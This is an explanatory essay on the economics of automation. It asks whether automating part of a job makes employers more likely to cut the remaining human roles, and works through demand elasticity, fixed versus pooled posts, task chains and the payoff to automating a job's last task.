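# The ratchet effect of automation: whether partial automation leads employers to cut the remaining human roles

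## What does the ratchet claim say?

The ratchet claim is that once an employer automates part of a job, further cuts to that role become more likely and are rarely reversed. The name comes from the ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. The opposing view is that the worker stays, concentrates on the tasks machines do badly, and gets more done. Both views are older than artificial intelligence, but AI has made the question matter to lawyers and programmers as well as factory workers.

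Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the hopeful view at a press briefing in New York on 5 May 2026. If you automate 90 per cent of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth grows to fill the working day while each person becomes about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was borrowing from the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century economist's observation that more efficient steam engines increased total coal consumption. By the same reasoning, people buy more legal advice when it becomes cheaper. Amodei added that companies can choose to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with what they have, which takes creativity.

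In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans applies the remark to a lawyer. In the good case, software reviews the routine documents and the lawyer spends the freed hours on strategy and on what the client wants. The service improves, its price falls and demand may grow. But lawyers who have lost 90 per cent of their work to software might just have less to do, and then the firm would need fewer of them. Gans does not predict the outcome, and argues that the 90 per cent figure is not enough to tell which will happen.

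The arithmetic supports him. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week and software automates 90 per cent of those hours. That leaves 40 hours of human work, enough for one full-time job. All ten people keep full-time jobs only if the volume of work rises tenfold, each remaining task gets ten times as much attention, or some combination of the two has the same effect. This may happen in some trades, but it would require a large increase.

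Amodei's view is gloomier than the May remark suggests. He had earlier made the same argument about software engineers, as reported in City AM's *Anthropic boss ‘concerned’ about AI’s impact on jobs*: if Claude writes 90 per cent of the code, a company needs just as many engineers and perhaps more. But in the June 2026 Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called the productivity gain "the usual hump" and said that the automated share eventually gets close to 100 per cent. He also said there were early signs inside Anthropic that AI no longer made some engineers more productive, because it was better for the AI to do the work alone. So Amodei and Gans both allow that the remaining people may go. In these remarks, neither says whether automating the first 90 per cent helps to bring about the loss of the last ten, which is what the ratchet claim asserts.

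### Tasks, jobs and the demand for labour

Suppose a clerk at a building supplies firm enters suppliers' bills into the ledger, checks each bill against the order, phones the supplier when the two disagree, and approves the bill for payment. Each of these activities is a task, and the job bundle is the whole set of tasks that the firm assigns to one worker and pays for together. The firm has partially automated the job if machines do some of the tasks and a person does the rest, for example if software enters and checks the bills while the clerk still phones suppliers and approves payments.

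The effect of partial automation depends partly on why the firm bundles these tasks. In Gans's model (*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, 2026), a job's wage reflects its most expert task, so having an expensive worker type in bills is wasteful. But splitting the work also creates extra work, because whoever receives it must reconstruct what the previous person did. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, build on the similar point that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. In their account, if a firm can easily separate the tasks, AI takes some of them and the job narrows; otherwise, AI improves the work and the person stays. Typing in bills looks easy to separate from the rest of the clerk's job, but ringing a supplier is harder to separate from deciding whether to pay.

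Economists usually describe what happens next with the framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). It has three forces, and the accounts office can illustrate all of them.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. The software now enters the bills, so the firm needs less of its clerks' time for each bill.

The productivity effect works in the other direction. Because processing a bill now costs less, the firm can lower its prices and sell more. The extra sales bring extra bills, some of which still need a telephone call. This effect is probably small for an accounts office, since cheaper paperwork does little to increase demand for bricks, but it could be large for the lawyer.

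The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Somebody may now have to look for forged bills designed to fool the software, or investigate why it keeps misreading one supplier's discounts. The firm may give this work to a systems specialist rather than the clerk, which would restore some demand for labour in the economy but not in the accounts office.

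The record for the economy as a whole is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the United States over three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. A systematic review, *Technology and jobs* (2022), found more studies supporting the labour-creating effects than supporting replacement. But a count of studies doesn't measure the size of the effects, and this one predates the spread of generative AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes past displacement as largely self-correcting, but cites evidence that displacement has intensified over four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

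None of this can confirm or refute a ratchet, because the ratchet claim concerns one role at one employer. A country can create plenty of new jobs even if every accounts office in it loses all its staff. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives a simple example of the local effect, in which a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to supervise them. Output per worker rises and employment at the shop falls. The ratchet claim is about whether this change leads the shop to cut the remaining employee's job too.

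### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The employer first automates the less important tasks, where mistakes are cheap, and keeps people for the rest.
2. The remaining human work does not grow enough to fill the freed hours, so the employer cuts posts or stops filling vacancies.
3. This first round makes the next one easier or more profitable than it would otherwise have been. The firm has reorganised its work around the system, for instance, or has collected a record of the mistakes its staff had to correct.
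4. The employer judges the system good enough for the important tasks too, and cuts the people who remain.
5. When conditions change back, the posts do not return.

Amodei's remark of May 2026 effectively denies premise 2. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) raises a different objection, to premise 4. In its model, each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so moving from partial to full automation can cost orders of magnitude more than partial automation did. It is therefore often cheapest in the long run to automate only part of the work. In the accounts office, the clerk who rings suppliers would keep the job because perfecting the software would cost more than the clerk's salary.

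The ratchet claim depends most on premise 3, which people most often leave out. According to Tawil, those most alarmed about AI and jobs argue that AI will soon be able to do most white-collar tasks, that employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and that too few new jobs will appear. All of that could be true without a ratchet, because employers could go from full staffing to none in one step, or cut in stages only because better systems kept arriving.

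It therefore helps to split the claim in two. Dependence is the first half: an earlier round of automation raises the chance, or the profit, of a later one. In symbols, with R1 for the first round, R2 for the second and T for the quality and price of the technology on offer, the claim about chance is

P(R2 | R1, T) > P(R2 | no R1, T).

T must appear on both sides so that we compare employers who could buy the same machines at the same price and who differ only in whether they had already automated something.

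The second half of the claim is persistence, meaning that posts the employer cut do not return when conditions change back. Suppose clerks' wages rise, the firm automates and cuts its clerks from ten to four, and wages then fall to their old level. The cut has persisted if the firm stays at four clerks instead of going back to ten.

Either half of the claim can hold without the other. A firm would show dependence without persistence if it automated bill entry, found that this made the telephone calls easy to automate, dismissed everyone, and then rehired after a year of angry suppliers. A firm that automates once, never rehires and never automates anything else shows persistence without dependence. A firm shows the full ratchet only if it automates more because it has already started, and then stays at that level of automation.

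Dependence between tasks does not by itself lead employers to cut jobs in stages. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which the payoff to automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, but a firm in that model can automate a whole run of steps at once. Gans likewise expects that firms may adopt a package of tools together, because automating one task changes the return to automating another. For cuts to come in stages, the first round must leave behind something that the employer could not have had at the start, such as experience or a rebuilt workflow.

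### The rival explanation

The simplest alternative explanation is that technology kept improving. On this account, machines became good enough for the easy tasks first and the hard ones later. Employers cut jobs each time, and the first cut did not influence the second.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how farming was automated in stages. Better ploughs made farmers more efficient at parts of the job. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, and farmers did a shrinking share of the work but produced more, so their wages and perhaps even their numbers kept rising. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago; the share is now in the low single digits. The same sequence could have occurred even if farmers who bought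 seed drills were no more likely to buy combines than neighbours who had not, so it need not reflect a ratchet, even though it looks like one.

Amodei's account of AI is harder to classify. He argues that AI will fill the gaps that earlier machines left for people, because developers collect the tasks at which a model fails, partly from customers, and train the next model on them. Across the industry this resembles dependence, since partial automation supplies the material for further automation. But an employer who never used the first model can buy the second on the same terms as everyone else, so the improvement that affects its staff does not depend on its own use of the earlier model.

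A steady advance in automation does not show which explanation is right. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automation only increases, and in the long run machines do everything. This holds whatever stock of data the economy starts with. An observer who saw only employment falling could not tell whether each step of automation had caused the next.

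### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most useful comparison is between similar employers who face the same new technology but differ in whether they had already automated some of the work. Imagine 200 firms with accounts offices like the one above. In 2022, half of them bought software to enter bills because clerks were briefly scarce in their towns. In 2026, a system that can also settle disputes with suppliers goes on sale. If 40 firms in each half dismiss their last clerks within two years, the earlier round made no difference, which supports the rival explanation. If 60 of the early adopters dismiss theirs but only 20 of the other firms do, that is evidence of dependence.

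Managers who like automation will buy early and buy again, which would produce the same 60 and 20 even if the first round had no effect on the second. First purchases prompted by a temporary local shortage of clerks are a better test, because the shortage has little to do with the managers' tastes. But the shortage must have ended by 2026, or it would drive the second round as well.

The timing of cuts is a weaker test. If a firm makes a second round of cuts when the software has neither improved nor become cheaper, a change in the software does not obviously explain them. But firms are slow to adjust, so the second round may be a late response to the original software.

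Headcounts alone will not be enough for either test. Gans also asks for records of how workers divided their time among tasks before and after adoption, measures of the quality of the remaining work, and vacancy data that would reveal new specialist roles. Pay can mislead as well, because a rise in wages does not show that a job is safe. In his example, an accounting clerk loses the routine bookkeeping and keeps the exceptions. Fewer people qualify for the job, so wages can rise while employment falls.

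Persistence needs its own test. *The Ratchet Effect of Labor Automation* (Grensing-Pophal) uses "ratchet effect" for employers adopting machines during a labour shortage and keeping them after it ends. (Economists who study incentives use the term for an employer who raises a target once workers have met it.) The article argues from sunk costs that a company that has spent heavily on robots will not return to its old methods to save a few dollars an hour on wages. It claims that automation persists, without suggesting that the first robots lead to more. It supports this with plausible reasoning and the example of Walmart's purchase of a robotics company, but gives no data on whether the posts came back. A test would need a case in which the shortage ended while the machines stayed about as good and as cheap as before. If the machines improved in the meantime, conditions did not return to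 what they were, and the missing posts may only show that the employer would have automated by then anyway.

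## When does automating part of a job reduce headcount?

Whether a first round of automation eliminates jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. The usual measure is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one per cent. Demand is elastic when that figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

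### The headcount formula

In Bessen's (2019) model in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, each worker produces A units and earns a wage w. In a competitive market, the price falls to the labour cost of one unit, so p = w/A. If customers buy D(p) units at that price, the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. When A rises, each unit needs less labour (the displacement effect), but the price also falls, which raises sales (the productivity effect). Bessen shows that employment rises when the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

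Now take 100 people and let software do 40 per cent of their work. Each unit needs 60 per cent of the labour it did, so the price falls to 60 per cent of its old level. If the elasticity is ε at every price, sales grow to 0.6^(−ε) times what they were, and

headcount = 100 × 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 100 × 0.6^(1−ε).

At an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 29 per cent and about 77 of the 100 people remain. At 1, sales rise by 67 per cent, just enough to keep all 100. At 1.5, sales more than double and the industry needs about 129 people.

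At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula gives the tenfold rise in sales that would save every job in Amodei's 90 per cent case. At 0.5, only 32 of every 100 jobs would remain. Above 1, headcount keeps growing as machines take more of the work, until they take all of it. Bessen notes that demand for the product then no longer affects employment, because making it requires no people. Full automation of an occupation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operators, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

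Partial automation can coincide with job growth. Bessen's example is electronic discovery, in which software searches the documents in a lawsuit. The market for it boomed, and paralegal employment rose.

### How much the assumptions matter

Most of the formula's assumptions favour keeping jobs: labour is the product's only cost, the software is free, and customers receive the whole saving. If any of these is false, the price falls by less. If P is the new price as a fraction of the old one, headcount becomes 100 × 0.6 × P^(−ε). The table shows how many of the 100 people remain.

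| Assumption | Fall in price | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the whole price, software is free, customers get all the savings | 40% | 77 | 100 | 129 |
| Software costs a quarter as much as the labour it replaces | 30% | 72 | 86 | 102 |
| Labour makes up half the price | 20% | 67 | 75 | 84 |
| Labour makes up 2 per cent of the price | 0.8% | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| Employers keep all the savings | none | 60 | 60 | 60 |

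When labour makes up half the price, the elasticity has to reach about 2.3 before all 100 people keep their jobs. The 2 per cent row better fits the accounts office at the building supplies firm. There, about 40 of every 100 clerks become surplus at any likely elasticity, unless the firm finds more work for them. The argument that cheaper work increases demand is much stronger for people who make what the customer buys than for the staff who support them.

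A constant elasticity is also doubtful over a price cut as large as 40 per cent, because demand tends to become less elastic as a market fills. Bessen also assumes that the industry is too small to affect its customers' incomes. *The AI Layoff Trap* instead models displaced workers as spending less, so total spending on the firms' output falls linearly as the average share of automated tasks rises. All the firms sell at one market price, so each firm's job cuts reduce the others' revenue too. If many industries automated together, sales would grow by less than the formula implies.

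An employer may cut fewer jobs than the formula implies, for two reasons. First, the formula describes a whole industry, and an employer that automates before its rivals can take their customers. Its headcount may hold steady while theirs falls, at least until they buy the same software. Second, workers may spend the freed hours doing their remaining tasks better (the focus effect), which leaves fewer surplus hours.

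The formula also assumes that only people can do the remaining 60 per cent of the work, so every extra sale creates work for people. This assumption may matter most for AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers that compete with people for whole positions, including the new ones that growing firms create. At an elasticity of 1.5, the formula gives a rise in headcount to 129, but unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. The rise in unemployment nearly disappears only at elasticities of 4 and 8. At 1.5, reduced hiring also accounts for more of the loss than layoffs do (13.0 workers against 8.6), so counting only layoffs would miss most of it.

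This is hard to apply because no one knows the elasticities. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report published by OpenAI, Richmond (2026) used the company's GPT-5.4 model to estimate them for more than 900 US occupations, based on how much more of an occupation's output customers would buy over two or three years if it became 10 per cent cheaper. The estimates for software developers and graphic designers were among the highest, while home health aides were at 0.8 and teachers between 0.3 and 0.45. Combining these figures with measures of what AI can do and where people remain necessary, Richmond puts 12 per cent of jobs in occupations that could grow with AI, 24 per cent in occupations that will still need people but perhaps fewer of them, and 18 per cent in occupations at higher risk of automation in the short term. The rest should see less immediate change.

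These are a language model's guesses, and Richmond describes elasticity as the least directly observed part of the framework. The report calls the estimates largely consistent with the economics literature, but the published figure it cites for teachers in Wisconsin is 0.72. Raising the elasticity from 0.45 to 0.72 in the headcount formula raises the number of people kept from 76 to 87. The sorting is useful mainly as a reminder that exposure to AI is not the same as job loss.

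### Pooled work and fixed posts

The formula also treats 100 people as a total number of hours that employers can cut by any amount. This holds for pooled work, where many people share the same tasks and headcount can fall in proportion to the time saved. If ten clerks in a central accounts office take bills from the same queue and software saves 40 per cent of their time, six clerks can clear the queue. The firm can cut four posts at once, or leave them empty as people resign.

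If the same ten clerks work in ten branches, one to each, and somebody has to be at the desk during opening hours, the firm still needs all ten, even though the software saves 40 per cent of their time. This is fixed-post work, in which each vehicle, site or shift needs at least one whole person until machines can do every essential task. The freed hours go into slack, other duties or more attention to customers. The wage bill does not fall, so the firm has no wage savings to pass on, and the sales effect in the formula does not occur.

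Truck driving is a fixed-post job with few essential tasks. Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that other people handle the logistics and loading on long-haul routes, so the driver's job is mostly to move the truck safely from one place to another. If every truck in a fleet makes the whole journey, the firm still needs all its drivers when software can steer on the motorway but not through a town, and needs none once it can do both. Imas also argues that if a firm automates one of a job's 20 tasks, it still needs a person for the other 19. When one driver works alone in a cab, the firm therefore still needs that driver. When a pool of clerks shares the work, the firm still needs some of them, but the number depends on demand.

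A rule that a person must be involved does not necessarily protect a post. Richmond notes that teachers have to be in the classroom even if AI writes the lesson plans and marks the homework, so the post is fixed for as long as the class needs a teacher in the room. Richmond also expects court reporters to keep their jobs in the near term, because most jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. This seems weaker protection. If the law requires only certification, one reporter could check and sign the transcripts from several courtrooms, and the work becomes pooled. Only a rule that requires a reporter in every courtroom keeps the posts. Richmond makes a similar point about lawyers, who may remain legally necessary while each one handles far more cases and the profession shrinks.

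Employers can sometimes pool fixed-post work in one place. The firm with ten branches could send all its bills to a single office, close the desks and cut four clerks. Without pooling, headcount in fixed-post work may stay level for years while machines take over one task after another, and then fall by a whole person per vehicle or site. A long period without cuts is therefore poor evidence that a fixed post is safe.

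### Which tasks the machines take

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it matters which tasks are automated, as well as how many hours of work they took, because the tasks that remain determine who can do the job.

Autor and Thompson's model ranks tasks by the expertise they require and assumes that anyone who can do a task can also do all the easier ones. Workers must do every task in their occupation that machines do not, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter. If software automates the easier tasks, workers spend their time on the harder ones. Each worker produces more and few other people qualify, so pay rises while employment falls relative to other occupations. If software automates the hardest tasks, people who previously could not do the job can now apply, so employment rises and the added competition pushes pay down. The same task can be hard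 for one occupation and easy for another. Their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* gives the example of proofreading, which is a minor chore for a professor but an expert task for an editorial assistant.

To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in US government catalogues from 1977 and 2018. They combined these with census and survey data on pay and employment in 1980 and 2018. Because the catalogues describe the same task in different words, they used a language model to turn each description into a set of numbers representing its meaning, then matched descriptions with similar numbers. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018. For example, operating a keypunch machine was removed from the file clerk's tasks, while putting papers in cabinets remained.

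They measured expertise by the words in each description, taking rare words from a particular field, such as an electrician's "conduit", as a sign of an expert task. This measure is crude. Managers' duties, for example, can score low because the catalogues describe them vaguely. But higher scores go with higher pay, and the scores alone account for about a third of the variation in wages between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

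Employment moved as the model predicts. When changes in its tasks raised an occupation's average expertise by a tenth of a standard deviation, its employment over a decade was about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, for a given change in the number of tasks. An occupation that gained 10 per cent more tasks had about 14 per cent more employment. An occupation that loses its easier tasks therefore tends to shrink, because there is less to do and fewer people qualify to do the rest.

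Autor and Thompson's main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks. In 1980, both did a great deal of routine work that computers later took over. Accounting software removed filing and basic arithmetic, leaving the clerks with difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Scanners and stock systems removed the tracking and price calculations that had required training, leaving mostly counting and stocking. They report that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent after inflation while their employment fell by 32 per cent, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent and their employment rose by 175 per cent, from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

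Weak demand for accounting work, and not only a shortage of qualified people, may explain the fall in accounting clerks. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may have run out of extra accounting work to give the clerks. The headcount formula produces the same 32 per cent fall if software takes 40 per cent of the work and the demand elasticity is about 0.25. In the model, an occupation that loses only its easier tasks keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. Something else must therefore have helped to eliminate half a million clerk jobs, and weak demand is a good candidate.

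The pay figures also need care because they are averages for whoever held the job in each year. They can rise because less skilled clerks left, even if no individual clerk got a rise. Autor and Thompson could not confidently separate this effect from actual pay rises. Online shopping also created an enormous amount of warehouse work over the same period, which surely explains some of the 175 per cent increase for inventory clerks.

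Autor and Thompson also ran a stricter test, using the routine tasks each occupation had in 1977 to predict what computers would later remove. The results for pay held up, but the result for employment was close to zero until they dropped telephone operators and three groups of machine operators, four occupations whose employment had collapsed. They explain that these cases run counter to their model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines cannot do. That assumption is reasonable for studying partial automation, but it excludes the occupations that matter most to the ratchet claim, those where machines went on to take over nearly all the tasks.

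The study supports an early part of the ratchet argument. Automating the tasks that need less training can coincide with a decline in an occupation's employment, even when the remaining workers are better paid. The match is imperfect, though, because the ratchet argument starts with tasks where mistakes do little harm, and these are not always the tasks that need the least training. Approving a payment, for example, takes little expertise, but a mistake can be very expensive.

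Whether a second round of cuts follows is a separate question. The closest example in Autor and Thompson is Amazon's warehouses, where software first removed much of the thinking from the work and the company hired huge numbers of people. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. That would be a second round, but it is still mostly a plan, and better robots could explain it even if the earlier software played no part.

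The occupational data compare only two dates and do not track individual employers, so they cannot show whether employers cut jobs once or repeatedly. The figures are equally consistent with an accounts office that cut a third of its clerks in 1985 and none afterwards, and with one that cut a few more after every upgrade.

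## Why might one round of automation make the next more profitable?

An employer that has automated part of a job might gain more from automating the rest than an employer that has automated none of it. One possible reason is that a person working between two automated tasks adds an extra round of checking. Another is that automating a worker's last task saves the whole salary, while automating an earlier one may save nothing. The firm may also have already split up, standardised and recorded the work, which makes it easier to automate. The ratchet argument holds only if at least one of these reasons is true and gives employers that have already automated something an advantage over others who could buy the same software.

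### Chains of tasks

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton, Immorlica, Lucier and Shahidi model production as a sequence of steps, which are tasks done in a fixed order. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output to the next AI step without anyone checking it.

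In the accounts office, software might enter a supplier's bill (automated), then compare it with the order and show the clerk the result (augmented). The clerk would then phone the supplier (manual). The two software steps form an AI chain, which means consecutive steps done by AI where a person checks only the last output.

Suppose AI gets step i right with probability q_i, and a failure at one step does not affect the chance of failure at another. The chain works only if every step in it works, so one attempt succeeds with probability ∏q_i, the product of the separate probabilities. The worker spends time t_r on instructing the AI and checking the last output, and runs the chain again if the output is wrong. That takes 1/∏q_i attempts on average, so the chain's expected cost in working time is

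t_r / ∏q_i.

A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt still needs only one check. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a three-step example. Their figures are below, with the times read as minutes.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
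| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the firm gives each step to whoever does it in less time, a person does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Only about one attempt in four succeeds, but each failed attempt takes only four minutes, and nobody spends 25 minutes on step 1.

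A person does step 2 almost twice as fast as AI. Chaining step 2 with step 3 alone would also be slower, taking 14.8 minutes rather than 10.4 for handling the two separately. The firm gives step 2 to AI only because it lies between two steps that the firm wants in the same chain.

The example optimistically assumes that a four-minute check at the end reveals a mistake made anywhere in the chain. But the chain would still be faster than the 35.4-minute arrangement as long as the final check took less than about nine minutes.

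In Proposition 1, Demirer and colleagues prove two general results about steps like this one. However much better a person is at a step, some set of neighbouring steps would make it cheaper to give the step to AI. And once AI does the step, making AI more reliable at it or at its neighbours never returns it to the person, as long as the times in the table stay the same. Both results only compare ways of arranging three neighbouring steps while the rest of the workflow stays fixed, so the cheapest arrangement of the whole workflow might still leave the step with a person. The second result also covers only improvements in AI, so the person could get the step back if checking became slower.

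Firms in the model choose the cheapest arrangement from scratch each time, so earlier automation doesn't affect their choice. It would if installing AI cost money. Suppose that putting AI on a step costs the equivalent of ten minutes for every item the firm will ever process. A firm that does everything by hand spends 39 minutes on an item. Automating the full chain would cost it the equivalent of 30 minutes per item and save only 23.4, and automating only part of the chain would also cost more than it saved, so the firm stays with manual work. A firm that already has AI on steps 1 and 3 needs to add it only to the remaining step, which costs the equivalent of ten minutes per item and saves about 20, so it automates that step too. Both firms face the same technology and prices, so they choose differently only because of the earlier purchase.

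Even without installation costs, the model can produce cuts in stages simply because AI improves. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at an easy step with probability α and at a hard one with probability α^11, where α is the quality of the AI. The firm uses no AI when α is below 0.5, uses it only for the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and uses it for both steps in a chain above that. An observer would see one round of automation, a long pause, and then a second round after a tiny improvement in the software, even though the first round contributed nothing to the second. This makes the timing of cuts an even weaker test, since a small upgrade can cause a large reorganisation by itself.

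The order of the steps also matters. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, two steps suit AI fairly well and two do not. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both. In an interview with Burnham in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Shahidi compared teachers who lecture with tutors. Lecturers prepare their material in advance, which leaves a run of steps that AI could do together, while tutors go back and forth with a student and offer few such runs. Chaining therefore gives no reason to expect further automation in every partly automated job, because a step that AI does poorly can keep the suitable steps around it from being automated.

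### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested the model using O*NET, a US government database of roughly 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had already judged which of these tasks a language model could speed up, and Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to the same list, showing which tasks people gave to AI. The test also required the order of the tasks, which O*NET does not give, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence.

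They also used a second collection, in which working groups of practitioners had listed, in order, the steps of business processes such as procurement. It covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes. It has no information on AI use, so they assigned each step the AI use of the most similar O*NET task. Only 15 per cent of the steps had a close enough match, and they treated the rest as work that AI does not do.

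The first prediction is that AI does steps that are next to each other. In the occupations, the average run of AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, longer than in 1,000 random shuffles of the same tasks. In the business processes, the average run was 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 when shuffled. The difference is real but small, and most "chains" are a single step.

The closest test of dependence between tasks compares similar tasks in different occupations. Across 10,708 tasks, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. Much of this gap came from differences between types of work. When Demirer and colleagues compared only within families of occupations, or within the same kind of task, the gap fell to between 4 and 6 points, and tasks two places away made no detectable difference. AI does about 13 per cent of the tasks in the O*NET sample,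 so 4 to 6 points is still a fair amount. But the estimates shrank, and often lost statistical significance, when they counted only the tasks that matter most for job cuts, which are those that people hand over to AI completely.

The third prediction is that AI does less in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered. In the business processes, one standard deviation more scatter was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use. This estimate ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 depending on how strictly Demirer and colleagues matched steps to O*NET tasks. They found no detectable effect in the occupations, although an earlier draft had listed a job-level effect among its findings.

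A language model used to order the tasks might put tasks on similar subjects side by side. Since AI tends to be good or bad at whole subjects, that alone would produce runs of AI tasks. To check the model's ordering, Demirer and colleagues gave it shuffled lists of steps from 345 documented processes. It put 70 per cent of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and reproduced the full sequence in 24 per cent of cases. On computer logs of work that organisations had carried out, such as loan applications and hospital sepsis care, it got 68 per cent of neighbouring pairs right. The orderings are therefore informative but very noisy. When the request was reworded, the model's answers matched its own earlier ones more closely than they matched the practitioners', so their consistency doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

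A bigger limitation for the ratchet claim is that these data are a snapshot of what Claude's users asked for and do not follow any employer over time. They therefore cannot show whether AI took over one task and then a neighbouring one, or whether people handed over both at the same time.

### The payoff to the last task

Suppose a car park pays an attendant $60,000 a year to take payments, free the barrier when it sticks, help drivers who have lost their tickets and keep watch at night. The firm needs the attendant as long as any of these tasks requires a person, so a payment machine, a barrier that resets itself and a help line for lost tickets save no wages, even together. Once cameras can do the night watch as well, the firm can cut the job and save the whole $60,000.

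Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The investment is worth far more if that task is the only one left in the job, because the firm can then replace the worker. Firms should therefore try hardest to automate jobs with few remaining tasks. Imas contrasts warehouse jobs, many of which consist of a narrow activity such as picking or packing, with management consulting, which combines at least seven or eight activities.

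Whether an employer automates the rest of a job can depend on how much of it is already automated. Suppose each of a car park attendant's four tasks costs $90,000 to automate, and the equipment lasts five years, over which the attendant would earn $300,000. A car park with no machines would have to spend $360,000 to save $300,000, so it keeps the attendant. One that already has three of the four machines can save the same amount by spending $90,000. At any price between $75,000 and $300,000 per task, only the car park with three machines would dismiss the attendant. Below that range both would, and above it neither would.

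The argument needs some reason other than wages for buying the first three machines, which saved no wages, because an employer interested only in wages would buy all four or none. Plausibly, payment machines may reduce theft, drivers may like paying by phone, or a supplier may sell the barrier and the help line as a package.

A reader commenting on Imas's newsletter saw this problem and predicted that firms would wait. Nineteen of a job's 20 tasks would become automatable elsewhere, and then each firm would automate the last one and the job would suddenly disappear. If that is right, workers would lose their jobs with no earlier round of cuts at their own firm. This would also be a case of the rival explanation, since any employer could buy the finished system.

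The payoff also has to be weighed against the cost of automating the last task, which is often last because it is the hardest. That cost may exceed the salary saved. Saving one attendant's wages justifies spending up to $300,000, which would not pay for much research into night security. A company that could sell the same system to a thousand car parks might spend far more, but then the incentive acts mainly on the seller, and its new customers benefit as much as its old ones. The remaining task may also become more valuable when a person does it, as the O-ring model of production implies.

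In pooled work, each round of automation saves money, so savings jump less at the end. But a shrinking pool can become a fixed post. If ten clerks in a central office become four and then one, the last clerk may have to be there all day to answer suppliers' calls, however few there are. Further automation then saves the firm nothing until software can take the calls too.

Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, finds a related pattern that does not depend on wages. In this model, people get better at one task by doing related ones. For example, a clerk who types in some of the bills learns which suppliers make mistakes and so handles disputes better. The firm may therefore leave part of the typing to the clerk even though software could do all of it, so automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because the firm no longer has to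 keep anyone in practice and can use the earlier software fully. This gives a firm that has started automating a reason to continue, and a firm that has not started a reason to automate everything at once.

### Preparing work for machines

The idea that dividing work prepares it for machines is nearly two centuries old. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, the English mathematician Charles Babbage argued that dividing work lets an employer buy exactly the skill each process needs, and that this applies to mental as well as manual work. His main example was a French project to calculate mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into numbers, and 60 to 80 people did the rest by adding and subtracting.

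Babbage was building a machine that could do the adding. A machine that can only add can still produce the square numbers, for example, because you get from 1 to 4 by adding 3, from 4 to 9 by adding 5, and from 9 to 16 by adding 7. The French project had divided the work to save the time of scarce mathematicians, not to prepare it for a machine. But it reduced most of the job to addition, which a machine of the 1830s could perform.

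Babbage remarked that the division of labour reduces each process to the use of a simple tool, and that a machine joins these tools under a single source of power. Marx discussed this remark in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* and added that the division of labour also creates the simple tools.

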